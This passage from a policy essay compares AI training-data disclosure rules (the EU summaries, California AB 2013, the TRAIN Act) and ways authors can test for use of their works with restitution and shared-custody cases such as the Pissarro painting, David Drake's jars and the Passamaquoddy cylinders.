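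The light rule on licensed data assumes that rights holders know about the licences they have signed. A publisher does, but its authors may not. A novelist whose publisher had licensed its backlist would not learn of the licence from the summary. The advocacy group Open Future, whose proposals influenced the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size of the data.

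### Looking for one book in the summaries

*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) names one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit has collected since 2008. OpenAI does not specify which of the archive's many editions it used. Where the form requires domain names, OpenAI gives categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. It lists GPTBot as its only crawler but dates the crawling from March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of this material presumably came from another source. On the question of whether it had licences, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no, but added a third box, "Other", and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives. An author cannot tell from this summary whether OpenAI used a given book.

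Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its Claude Opus 5 model, has the same gap. It describes the sites Anthropic crawled by type, such as technical documentation, reference works and document-sharing sites, and says they include .com, .org and .net domains. More usefully for authors, it reports that some of the data comes from "acquired physical texts", which suggests that Anthropic turned printed matter into training data. But it gives no titles or numbers, so a novelist can't tell whose books were used, if any. xAI disclosed even less in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which names no datasets.

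The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It names and links to the main text, image and audio datasets and refers readers to a complete list. Anyone can download those datasets and search them for a passage from a book. This access matters because the institute trained the models with a method meant to stop them from repeating more than about 50 tokens of any text, so an author could not learn much by prompting Apertus to recite the book. The summary is still incomplete, because the institute ticked the boxes for crawlers and AI-generated training data but described neither.

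### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish a summary of training data began a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and most of the largest developers waited. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, and the lab thought another 46 models needed one.

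The threat of fines therefore produced many more summaries, but it did not make them specific. As of August, the lab had not found a provider that named the websites it crawled. The lab's grades are a poor guide to this problem because they average scores on up to 242 items, so a provider can earn a middling grade without completing the one field an author needs. OpenAI got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness for GPT-6 Astra. Bria AI, whose image generator is trained only on licensed pictures, got an A for usefulness in the January study, partly because the form requires little information about licensed data.

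The AI Office can now inspect models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, and it has opened a complaint tool, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the lab's tracker, the Office is investigating the summaries, but they may not be its first concern. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with safety and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that by October critics were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement.

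### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. They must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material. The copyright question goes further than anything in the EU form, but any developer that copies the open web has to answer yes, and the answer covers the whole collection rather than individual books. The statute sets no penalty of its own.

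OpenAI and Anthropic responded to California's training data law with broad descriptions that followed the statute's wording and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its dataset choices are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also claimed that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

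On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* notes that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in May it told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Supporters of the law have filed briefs, including the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that large technology companies keep too much about their AI systems secret. The advocacy group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected an opinion before the end of the year. The law remains in force during the appeal.

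California defends the law as a rule about commercial speech, arguing that it gives consumers facts that help them choose between AI products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). That defence suits the general descriptions developers have been posting much better than it would suit a list of every work, since few people choosing a chatbot would read such a list. A state that wanted to help authors find their books in training data would need a different justification, such as enforcing copyright.

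### A subpoena for training records

The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let copyright owners request a subpoena if they swore to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on their works. A federal court would then issue a subpoena for copies of the works, or for records that identify them with certainty (Senator Welch's office, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*, 2025). If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise.

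Of all these measures, this bill would come closest to answering the author's question, but the author would have to ask each developer separately and have some reason for suspicion first. US museums, by contrast, had to list the Native American remains they held without waiting for a tribe to ask. The bill would also do nothing for communities that do not own the copyright in their recordings.

Senator Peter Welch introduced the Senate version of the TRAIN Act in July 2025, and two representatives introduced a House version in January 2026, according to IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026). As of 30 August 2026, the Senate bill had not moved beyond introduction, according to PolicyRisk's *TRAIN Act*. Both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. A 2024 House bill lapsed this way. It would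 have required developers to file, 30 days before releasing a model, a summary of the copyrighted works they used.

### What outsiders can find out

Some training datasets have always been public, and others have leaked. In 2022 the start-up Spawning opened a website where artists could search for their pictures in LAION-5B. A year later *The Atlantic* published a search tool for Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used. In 2025 it released one for Library Genesis, a pirate library with some 7.5 million books, after court papers showed that Meta's staff had downloaded from it. A match proves that the collection contains the book, but not that a particular developer trained on that book, because the developer may have used only part of the collection.

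Researchers have therefore tried to test the model itself, usually by using the fact that training on a text makes its words more probable to the model. The tester feeds the model a passage, records the probability it gives to each successive word, and compares the result with results for passages it cannot have seen. But a model also finds some unfamiliar texts easy to predict because they are conventional or resemble other texts. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried such tests on models whose training data are public, so they knew the right answers. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing.

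A multiple-choice version has done better. Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss showed OpenAI's models paragraphs from 34 technical books alongside reworded copies and asked which version was the original. A model that picks the original far more often than chance was probably trained on it. With GPT-4o and paywalled paragraphs, a book old enough to be in the training data scored higher than one published too late to be there 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sample of books was small, and O'Reilly founded the company that publishes them.

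Even a test that good would give a single author only weak evidence. Suppose 10,000 novelists each test one book, and the developer used 2,000 of those books. If the test flags 80 per cent of the books the developer used and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest, it will flag 1,600 books from each group. A novelist with a positive result would therefore have an even chance that the developer used the book. That might be enough to justify a subpoena, but not a judgment.

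Nobody knows how often tests for whether a model trained on a particular work give false alarms. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring this would require a copy of the same model trained on everything except the disputed work, which only the developer could make. They regard two kinds of evidence as sound: getting the model to reproduce a long passage, as GEMA did with song lyrics, and planting a marker. To plant a marker, an author picks one of 1,000 equally likely random strings and hides it in a text before publishing it. A model that had not trained on the text would have only a one in a thousand chance of assigning that string a higher probability than the other 999. But markers cannot help with books already in circulation, and they may leave no detectable trace in a model. When Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid invented sentences in a small model's training data, existing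 tests missed those of medium length even after a hundred repetitions.

### Matching an output to its source

Publishing training data also makes it possible to search that data for text that matches a model's answers. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from the institute's models and finds word-for-word matches in several trillion tokens of training data within seconds. The institute warns against treating a match as a cause of the answer, so a match alone does not establish that a document's author should be paid for it.

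A work's contribution to a model is the difference its absence would have made. To measure this directly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the work and compare the answers. If a sentence appears on 5,000 web pages, the matching tool may find all of them, yet removing any one would change nothing. A model can also learn something about dialogue from a novel without repeating any of its phrases. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google compared an ordinary text search with a method that estimates how much each training text influenced a model. The search was better at finding texts that stated the fact in an answer, while the influence method was better at finding texts that had affected the answer. Payment by matches would therefore favour whoever wrote the most frequently repeated phrases and could miss the works that contributed most.

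### Trade secrets, scale and missing titles

Developers' strongest objection is that their data are trade secrets. Their mix of sources and filters probably gives them an advantage, and a rival could save money by copying a good list. The EU form already protects the mix by letting providers report total size in three very broad bands. Whether a developer used a particular novel is worth much less to a rival. CAIDP adds that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own secret. A developer could also keep its list private and run a search service that answers yes or no about a title, which would reveal little except to authors with a claim. Fear of such claims is presumably a large part of the objection, and courts should not accept it as a reason for secrecy.

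The second objection is scale. Industry representatives warned of crippling burdens when the European Parliament proposed fuller disclosure, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026). The burden of a bare list is small. If a developer trained on ten billion web pages and kept a 100-byte address for each, the one-terabyte list would fit on a cheap hard drive. The Swiss institute documented 17 trillion tokens of text. Disclosure is easier for a public project without commercial secrets, but OpenAI or Google could handle the work involved more easily.

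A stronger objection is that text often reaches a developer without a title or an author's name. The books in Books3 lacked both, but the *Atlantic* journalist Alex Reisner identified about 183,000 of the roughly 191,000 by writing programs that looked for their ISBNs. If the text has no ISBN, the author can supply a passage and the developer can search for it, much as OLMoTrace does. Neither method works if the developer has deleted the files.

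*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), from a group led by Stanford researchers, compares these rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. A shopper can decide not to buy a product after reading its label, but learning that a model was trained on "community and general-interest sites" gives an illustrator nothing to act on.

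### From disclosure to a duty to search

| Measure | What an author could learn or gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Large public datasets and the most-copied websites | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Broad descriptions, and whether the data include copyrighted works | In force; xAI has appealed |
| TRAIN Act | Whether one developer used the owner's works | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
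| European Parliament resolution | An itemised list of works | Adopted March 2026; not binding |
| French bill | A presumption of use in court | Passed by the Senate in April 2026 |

A duty to search would first need a list of works, or at least a search service that covers every work. The European Parliament asked for an itemised list in a resolution of 10 March 2026, which passed by 460 votes to 71 (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The authors' settlement with Anthropic produced a searchable list of books, but only after a lawsuit.

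A disclosure law would also need a rule for missing records, and lawmakers have proposed different versions. Under the TRAIN Act, courts would presume that a developer had used a work only if the developer failed to comply with a subpoena, so a company that truthfully said it had no records might escape the presumption. The European Parliament's version would apply the presumption whenever a provider had not fully met its disclosure duties, and a provider that lost in court would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs, according to Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Parliament's trigger is better because it penalizes poor record-keeping. The Commission has welcomed the resolution in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), but the resolution is not binding.

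The French bill would work without disclosure by presuming that a provider had used a protected work once some sign, such as the model's output, made this plausible. The provider could then prove otherwise. According to Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), the bill changes the rules of evidence without creating a new right. The Senate passed it unanimously, but 81 cultural and media organisations were still urging the National Assembly in May to schedule a debate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn't*. Under this rule, a test with many false alarms would become useful, because it would only have to make use of the work plausible.

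Finally, a search needs a deadline. The EU has set one for models that were on its market before August 2025, whose providers must publish summaries of their training data by 2 August 2027. Many of the lawsuits concern models of that age. But the form lets those providers leave gaps if they explain that the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. Under Parliament's presumption, an unexplained gap would count as evidence that the provider had used the work. Legislators would have to decide whether an explained gap should count too.

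## Shared custody: a Pissarro painting and David Drake's jars

Once a search has shown that a holder has disputed material, the two sides still have to decide who gets it. They can share custody, as when Nigeria took title to Berlin's Benin Bronzes and lent some back. Two such agreements in the United States, one over a Pissarro painting looted by the Nazis and the other over two jars by the enslaved potter David Drake, ended very differently, and much of the difference was due to their terms.

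### A painting that had to keep moving

Camille Pissarro finished *La Bergère rentrant des moutons* (Shepherdess Bringing in Sheep) in 1886. It later belonged to Yvonne and Raoul Meyer, a Jewish couple in France, and in 1941 the Nazis seized it from the bank vault where the family had put it. Raoul Meyer traced it to Switzerland in the early 1950s and sued the dealer who had it. A Basel court ruled against him in 1953. The five-year period for reclaiming stolen property from a good-faith buyer had run out in 1949, and he had not proved that the dealer acted in bad faith, according to *La Bergère*, a University of Geneva case note by Aleksanyan, Chechi and colleagues. The dealer then offered to sell him the painting. Meyer refused to pay for what he considered his own property, and lost track of it.

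The Weitzenhoffers, an Oklahoma oil family, bought the painting from a New York gallery in 1957, and it went to the University of Oklahoma's art museum as a bequest in 2000. In 2009 a curator in Indianapolis sent the museum letters confirming that Raoul Meyer had tried to get it back. His daughter Léone, whom he and his wife had adopted after the Nazis killed her birth parents, learned where it was only in 2012, from a blog post. She sued the following year.

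The university never disputed that the Nazis had stolen the painting from her family. It relied on time limits, on the Weitzenhoffers' good faith and on the argument that a New York court had no power over defendants in Oklahoma. The New York judge accepted the last argument, and the case moved to Oklahoma in 2015. The lawyer Agnes Peresztegi then mediated between the two sides, who both wanted the public to see the painting. The lawsuit had taken three years. Meyer's lawyer, Pierre Ciric, told KGOU (2016) that such lawsuits typically last eight to twelve.

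Under the settlement of February 2016, Meyer received title but no money. The painting would hang in a French museum for five years, then alternate between Oklahoma and France every three years, indefinitely. Meyer could not sell it without the university's agreement, and eventually had to give it to a French institution that both sides accepted. A label would tell the painting's history wherever it hung, and the text acknowledged that the Weitzenhoffers had bought it in good faith. Bowley (2021) reported in *French heir gives Pissarro stolen by the Nazis to a U.S. university* that the university paid for shipping and for insurance in transit, while Meyer was responsible for the painting in France. Meyer had few of an owner's powers, whereas Maria Altmann and her fellow heirs could sell their Klimts as soon as they had them.

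### Why Meyer went back to court

Meyer wanted to give the painting to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. The museum was happy to exhibit it but refused to take it into its permanent collection because of the cost and risk of sending it back and forth. According to the Center for Art Law, Meyer would lose the painting if she could not find a museum willing to accept the perpetual rotation. The Musée d'Orsay had no part in negotiating the terms it was expected to accept, whereas the Louvre and the Rijksmuseum worked out their own schedule when they agreed to share two Rembrandts in 2016.

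The law had also moved in her favour. Ten months after the settlement, the United States gave claimants to Nazi-looted art six years to sue from when they discovered where it was, which might have removed part of the university's defence. In September 2020 a Paris appeal court ordered the return of three paintings by André Derain to the heirs of the Jewish dealer René Gimpel. It relied on a French ordinance of 1945 that treats every later buyer of looted property as a buyer in bad faith, so the Weitzenhoffers could not have used their good faith as a defence under that rule.

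A few weeks later, with the painting due in Oklahoma the next summer, Meyer asked a Paris court to set the settlement aside. She said she had signed it because she feared she would never see the painting again. She and the Musée d'Orsay had already offered the university a loan exhibition, including works by Renoir, if the Pissarro could stay in France.

In November 2020 the federal judge in Oklahoma ordered Meyer to drop the French case, and in January 2021 held her in contempt for continuing it. The judge set a daily fine of $2,500 according to Aleksanyan and colleagues, or $1,500 according to *French heir renounces title to Nazi-looted Pissarro painting found in Oklahoma* (D'Arcy, 2021). In May the Paris court refused to impound the painting. It noted that both sides had given up the right to sue and that in 2016 a French court had declared the agreement enforceable in France.

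Meyer gave in before the Paris judges could rule on whether the settlement was valid. An amended agreement took effect on 27 May 2021. She transferred title to the university's foundation and paid it $500,000, and in return the university took over her obligations, according to OU Daily's *OU gets Pissarro painting after French heir, Holocaust survivor ends court fight*. D'Arcy puts the painting's value at $1.8 million, so her payment was more than a quarter of that. Meyer said, "I was heard but not listened to."

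The foundation did not intend to keep title for long. It undertook to transfer title to a French public institution or to Art in Embassies, a US State Department programme, and the rotation was to continue. The painting went to Oklahoma in July 2021 and was due back in France in 2024. Aleksanyan and colleagues describe its return to the United States as permanent, which does not fit the amended agreement. The foundation is the last confirmed owner. It is unclear whether it has found a French institution to take over or whether the painting returned to France as scheduled.

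Two American museum associations supported the university because they worried that museums would stop settling if heirs could reopen agreements. That worry is reasonable, since Meyer was rich and well advised, and she had signed. Aleksanyan and colleagues conclude that negotiated settlements depend on the parties' goodwill, but this one survived with very little goodwill because a judge could fine Meyer every day until she complied. However, no judge could make a French museum want the painting on those terms.

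### David Drake's jars

David Drake was born around 1800 and made thousands of stoneware vessels while enslaved in Old Edgefield, South Carolina. He signed and dated many of them and inscribed short poems in the clay, although the state had made it a crime for enslaved people to read and write. The Museum of Fine Arts in Boston acquired two of his large jars from 1857, one in 1997 and the other in 2011.

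On 29 October 2025 the Museum of Fine Arts, Boston (2025) announced that it had restored ownership of both jars to Drake's known descendants. It then bought back the "Poem Jar", on which Drake had written "I made this Jar = for cash/Though its called Lucre trash". The family kept the "Signed Jar", which is signed and dated but has no verse, and left it at the museum on long-term loan. *In historic move, MFA Boston returns works by 19th-century enslaved artist* (Finkel, 2025) reports that the loan is for at least two years and that the price of the "Poem Jar" is secret. The museum now has what the agreement calls a "certificate of ethical ownership" for the jar it bought.

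The family acts through the Dave the Potter Legacy Trust, which five of the oldest heirs run. About 15 relatives were taking part when the museum announced the agreement, and a website invites others to come forward. The trust also represents descendants who have not yet been identified, in case they make claims later. The museum could therefore settle with the relatives it knew of without excluding the rest, whereas Germany's new tribunal needs every heir to take part.

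Drake's relatives began to discuss his legacy in 2022, when the Boston museum and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York opened an exhibition of Edgefield pottery. They reached an agreement with the Boston museum three years later, without a lawsuit. Their lawyer, George Fatheree, enlisted an art history graduate to research the claim, according to LMU, the Los Angeles university where both had studied. The museum had already been researching Drake for its exhibition, so the two sides had few factual disputes.

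Of all the museum cases, Drake's is the closest to a claim by a creator. Heirs of a looted painting usually show that their family owned it before the theft, but Drake never legally owned his jars. They belonged to his enslaver, Lewis Miles, and anyone who bought one from Miles did so legally under the South Carolina law of 1857. The museum nevertheless treated the jars as stolen because, as its curator Ethan Lasser put it, "the artist is always the first owner of his work". The descendants speak of "broken title" in *In Historic Agreement, Boston’s Museum of Fine Arts Restores Pottery* (2025). On this view, if the maker never agreed to the first sale, no later sale can put that right. This comes close to Goetze's argument that people own what they make by their labour, and here a museum accepted it against its own interest.

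The comparison has limits. Drake's enslavement was a far greater wrong than anything AI developers have done to illustrators, who chose to publish their pictures and still have them, usually along with the copyright. The Boston museum also had a physical jar to return. But the museum, which bought the "Poem Jar" from a dealer in 1997, accepted that paying a dealer was not the same as paying the maker. Similarly, when AI developers license books from a publisher, or pictures from a website where artists post their work, the person who did the work may receive nothing.

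Drake's signature made the claim possible. Few enslaved potters signed their work, and a museum cannot return an unsigned jar to the maker's family if nobody knows who made it. AI developers have the same problem with text they receive without an author's name. Boston's decision covers only two of Drake's roughly 270 surviving pots. Fatheree has approached other museums and says he wants to persuade them rather than sue. Those museums could lose valuable jars, since one of Drake's sold for $1.56 million in 2021.

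### Gold lent to Ghana and sculptures lent by Nigeria

The loans of Asante gold reverse the Boston arrangement, since the claimant has the objects and the holder has kept title. British troops looted most of the Victoria and Albert Museum's 17 pieces from the royal palace in Kumasi in 1874, and the museum bought 13 of them at a London jeweller's sale. Under the National Heritage Act 1983, the museum cannot give them up because they were looted, according to the V&A's *Homecoming* (2024). The British Museum, which lent the other 15, is under a similar restriction. Tristram Hunt, the V&A's director, said the arrangement was "not restitution by the back door", MyJoyOnline reported.

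Both museums made their agreements with the Asante king, Osei Tutu II, not with Ghana's government. According to *The Art Newspaper* (2024), the deal originated in the king's visit to London in May 2023. The gold went on show in Kumasi a year later, and none of the large transfers of title to Nigeria put objects on display that quickly. In November 2026, after the British Museum's director visited the king, both museums extended the loans (Harris, 2026, *British Museum and Victoria and Albert Museum extend loan of Asante regalia*). They now run until 2030 (Graphic Online, 2026, *Asante gold regalia to remain in Kumasi*).

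The original terms were three years with an option of three more, so the extension appears to use up the time the king had negotiated. After that he has to ask again, and the museums may refuse. The opening exhibition in Kumasi also included seven objects that a California museum had given up permanently. Visitors might not have noticed any difference between these and the British loans, which have to go back.

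In September 2026 the Metropolitan Museum of Art settled on the opposite arrangement with Nigeria. A collector, Ceil Pulitzer, had wanted to give the museum three Nigerian sculptures, one of them an eighteenth-century figure of a queen mother from Benin. She supplied a detailed history of each, but it did not meet the museum's standard for accepting gifts (Nayyar 2026, *Met Museum Brokers Return of Three Artworks to Nigeria*). The works went to Nigeria instead, which is lending them to the museum for display in New York. The Met could have declined the gift and left the sculptures in a private collection. By involving Nigeria, it could show them without having to vouch for their history. A developer who is offered a dataset of doubtful origin could similarly ask the people it came from to own it and set the terms before any training starts.

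### Title, costs and a way out

| Arrangement | Owner | Where the object is | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pissarro, 2016 terms | Léone Meyer, with a duty to give it away | France and Oklahoma by turns | No end date |
| Pissarro, 2021 terms | The university's foundation, with a duty to pass title on | France and Oklahoma by turns | No end date |
| Drake's "Signed Jar" | Drake's descendants | Boston | Loan of at least two years |
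| Asante gold | Two British museums | Kumasi | 2030 |
| Three Nigerian sculptures | Nigeria | New York | Long-term loan |

Title alone does not make sharing work. Meyer had title to the painting, but she could not sell it, had to give it away and risked forfeiting it. The Drake family's title lets them collect their jar when the loan ends, or sell it, so the museum has to keep them content if it wants the jar to stay. The Asante king has possession but not that kind of power.

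Sharing one object between two continents is also expensive. Under the 2016 schedule, the Pissarro would cross the Atlantic nine times between 2021 and 2046, and every trip needs packing, insurance and a museum willing to accept the risk. The Musée d'Orsay declined to take this on permanently. The amended agreement required the university, which wanted the rotation most, to pay all the costs. The Drake and Met loans avoid most of this expense because the objects stay where they are.

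Above all, Meyer could not leave the agreement. A permanent arrangement made sense because both sides feared losing the painting, but its terms reflected their bargaining positions in February 2016, and the law changed within the year. A ten-year term would have let both sides reconsider. The university would reasonably object that it gave up title only because the painting was certain to come back. A shorter agreement would have had to offer it something else, such as the Renoir exhibition that Meyer and the Musée d'Orsay proposed in 2020.

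### Consent to training is not control of the model

Artists who contribute to an AI model would be sharing something that none of them owned before. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers at which a creative community can have a say. Storage covers where the files are and who can reach them. Circulation covers the terms on which files move, including credit, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model on the files, and who then holds, adapts and controls it. Artists' groups have built working rules for storage and circulation. They can usually refuse training, but once they agree to it, they have little say over the resulting model.

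Federated learning shows how wide the gap can be. In this method each participant trains a copy of the model on their own device and sends only the changed weights to a central server. In the standard version, the server combines them into a weighted average,

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where wₖ is participant k's version of the weights, nₖ is the number of examples that participant trained on, and n is the total. Google has used federated learning for its phone keyboard. The files never leave their owners, which sounds like the complete protection of custody, but whoever runs the server usually keeps the finished model. A group of photographers could retain every picture and still have no say over a model that imitates them. The formula also gives a studio with half the pictures half the influence on the weights, whatever share of the votes it has.

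The TRANSFER Data Trust is one working cooperative. It started when a gallery closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists, who own the trust as members. Each studio keeps its own archive, linked to the others so that a copy survives if one fails. The members vote every quarter on who looks after the archive, and once a year they share a commission on sales, though Perry and colleagues do not give the amounts. The payments come from selling art, so they are not evidence that an AI model can support its contributors. A member can withdraw work from the archive, but has no equivalent right over a model trained on it.

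The Serpentine gallery in London set up the Choral Data Trust, which involved AI from the start. Fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset for training, and the gallery appointed a data steward and worked out rules with lawyers. Outside partners could then train models on the recordings for *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the models, on what terms the models circulate, or what happens to the models now that the exhibition has closed.

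Herndon had gone further with her own voice. In 2021 she released Holly+, a model that sings in it, and set up a members' organisation to vote on which works made with it counted as official. When such a work sold, half the proceeds went to the artist who had made it, 40 per cent to the organisation and the rest to Herndon. Control of the model was shared, but only because one person who owned everything chose to share it. Fifteen choirs have to agree among themselves first, and the people whose work is in a web-scale dataset will never meet to reach an agreement.

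### Four things a developer could share

Money is the easiest thing to share, but sharing it least resembles shared custody. In 2023 Adobe began paying a yearly bonus to people whose pictures in its stock library helped train its image generator, Firefly, but Adobe sets the formula. Contributors who cannot inspect the accounts rely on the company's goodwill, as the Drake family would have if the museum alone had decided what the "Poem Jar" was worth. The number of contributors matters even more. If a model earned $10 million a year and 5 per cent went to the people whose work trained it, fifteen choirs would receive about $33,000 each, while a million illustrators would receive 50 cents each.

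Giving people a say over permitted uses suits those whose objection is not mainly about money. A choir might allow its recordings in an art exhibition but forbid advertising or the imitation of individual singers. A licence can list these uses, but a steward or a quarterly vote must decide the cases it doesn't cover. The developer also has to keep the weights on its own servers, because once it publishes them, anyone can run the model and nobody can enforce the list. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, has designed signals that let creators ask for conditions in return for training, including that the developer release the model openly. Perry and colleagues point out that these signals bind only developers who choose to honour them.

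Sharing access to a model costs much less than sharing access to a painting. A model can run in Paris and Oklahoma at once, so contributors and developer would not need a rotation like the one that did most to undo the Pissarro settlement. But copies that are free to make are also hard to get back, and contributors who told a developer to stop using a model would have to rely on sworn statements, as the FTC did with Everalbum.

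A data trust can combine these elements. It would owe its duties to the contributors, hold their rights, negotiate for all of them and receive the money. Its position would be strongest if it owned the weights and lent them to the developer for a fixed term. This is unrealistic for a large general model, because one trust's contributors supply a tiny part of its training data. It is much more feasible for an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Developers often adapt a general model by freezing its weights and training an adapter on new material. Suppose the weights in one layer form a grid with m rows and n columns. In low-rank adaptation, the common method, the developer trains two narrow grids, one m by r and the other r by n, and adds their product to the layer. This takes r(m + n) new numbers instead of mn. With 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, that is 65,536 instead of about 16.8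 million, or 0.4 per cent.

If the choirs' recordings affect only the adapter, a trust can own that file as the Drake family owns the "Signed Jar". It can lend the file to one developer, move it to another or end its use, and the general model goes back to what it was. This solves part of a problem Perry and colleagues leave open, how a contributor could withdraw after training, though a choir that wanted to leave would still need the others to retrain the adapter without it. But the developer could train another model on what the adapted one produced during the loan. The general model may also have learned from millions of works whose authors nobody asked, and the arrangement does nothing for those authors.

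Perry and colleagues warn that if the work of running a trust is unpaid, it falls to people who can afford to do it, and they may not be the people the trust exists for. TRANSFER pays for this work from commission. A trust without sales would need a fee from the developer, and should agree on that fee before handing anything over. The Musée d'Orsay's refusal shows that an owner who cannot pay for upkeep may end up giving the property away.

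Contributors have the most bargaining power before training, when a choir, for example, can decline to sing. An author whose book is already in a model can no longer withhold it, and needs a lawsuit or a statute to make the developer negotiate. Both kinds of contributor would do well to avoid perpetual terms while US courts are still deciding whether training is fair use. Meyer accepted perpetual terms ten months before the law improved for claimants. A licence that expires in two or three years lets both sides renegotiate once judges have settled the fair-use question.

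## Community control of recordings: the Passamaquoddy cylinders and Te Hiku Media

The Pissarro could hang in only one country at a time, and Léone Meyer and the University of Oklahoma went to court over which one. But an archive can hand over an exact copy of a sound recording and keep its own. AI training files can be copied the same way, so recordings are a closer comparison than paintings. Two communities have tried to control how outsiders use recordings of their voices. The Passamaquoddy, a Native American tribe in Maine, had to recover recordings that a visiting anthropologist made in 1890. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, made its own recordings and set the terms for their use before anyone else had them.

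### Three days in Calais

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took the new wax-cylinder phonograph to Calais, in eastern Maine, to test it before an expedition to the Southwest. Over three days Passamaquoddy speakers, mainly Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs, recorded songs, legends, creation stories and vocabulary for him. Each cylinder held only two or three minutes of sound, so he recorded fragments. He filled 36 cylinders, and the 31 that survive are the oldest known ethnographic field recordings, according to the Library of Congress's *Ancestral Voices*.

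The cylinders went to Harvard's Peabody Museum, which passed them to the Library of Congress in 1970. The tribe learned of them only in the early 1980s, when the Library was copying some 9,000 cylinders of Native American recordings onto tape and taking copies to the communities. Among the recordings, the Passamaquoddy found a funeral ceremony that they considered sacred and not for outsiders. Long Now's *Digital Repatriations* reports that the public had been able to listen to it for years.

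Selmore and Josephs evidently agreed to perform for Fewkes, but nobody could have asked them whether the recordings could be played in a listening room in Washington. According to the American Indian Policy Institute at Arizona State University (AIPI, 2019), researchers of that era mostly saw no need to seek or document permission, even for a tribe's most sensitive material.

The tapes were also hard to make out, because wax wears down a little with every playing. Even David Francis, one of the tribe's most fluent speakers, could not understand many passages. The legal scholar Jane Anderson reports in *From Creative Commons to Local Contexts* that the tribe could identify and translate only four cylinders. For about 35 years, the tribe had its recordings back but could not understand most of them.

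### What the Library of Congress gave back

In 2015 the Library's engineers played the cylinders on an Archeophone, a modern French machine with variable speed and a choice of needles to fit the wide grooves. They then removed layers of noise with software. Some speech became clear for the first time, and on other cylinders listeners could at least hear that someone was speaking, according to the Library of Congress' *Native American Heritage Month*.

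The Library sent the files to the tribe without asking for anything in return. *Recordings help tribe in reclaiming cultural past*, in The Quoddy Tides, explains that the Passamaquoddy could keep whatever they learned from the recordings to themselves. The Library badly needed that knowledge. Its catalogue listed the cylinders under Fewkes's name and gave Harvard as the rights holder, without mentioning that Passamaquoddy people had sung Passamaquoddy songs in their own language. Dwayne Tomah, the tribe's youngest fluent speaker, spent hours on each cylinder, and a panel of other fluent speakers reviewed the transcripts. At the Library in June 2018, Tomah sang a war song that nobody had performed in public for 128 years.

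Passamaquoddy elders and speakers agreed to release more than 70 per cent of the 31 recordings for education. Their conditions were that Passamaquoddy names appear in the record and that nobody use the songs commercially, according to *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026). The tribe also runs its own website, where it can restrict what outsiders hear. Donald Soctomah, its historic preservation officer, told The Quoddy Tides that in the past "people just took what they wanted".

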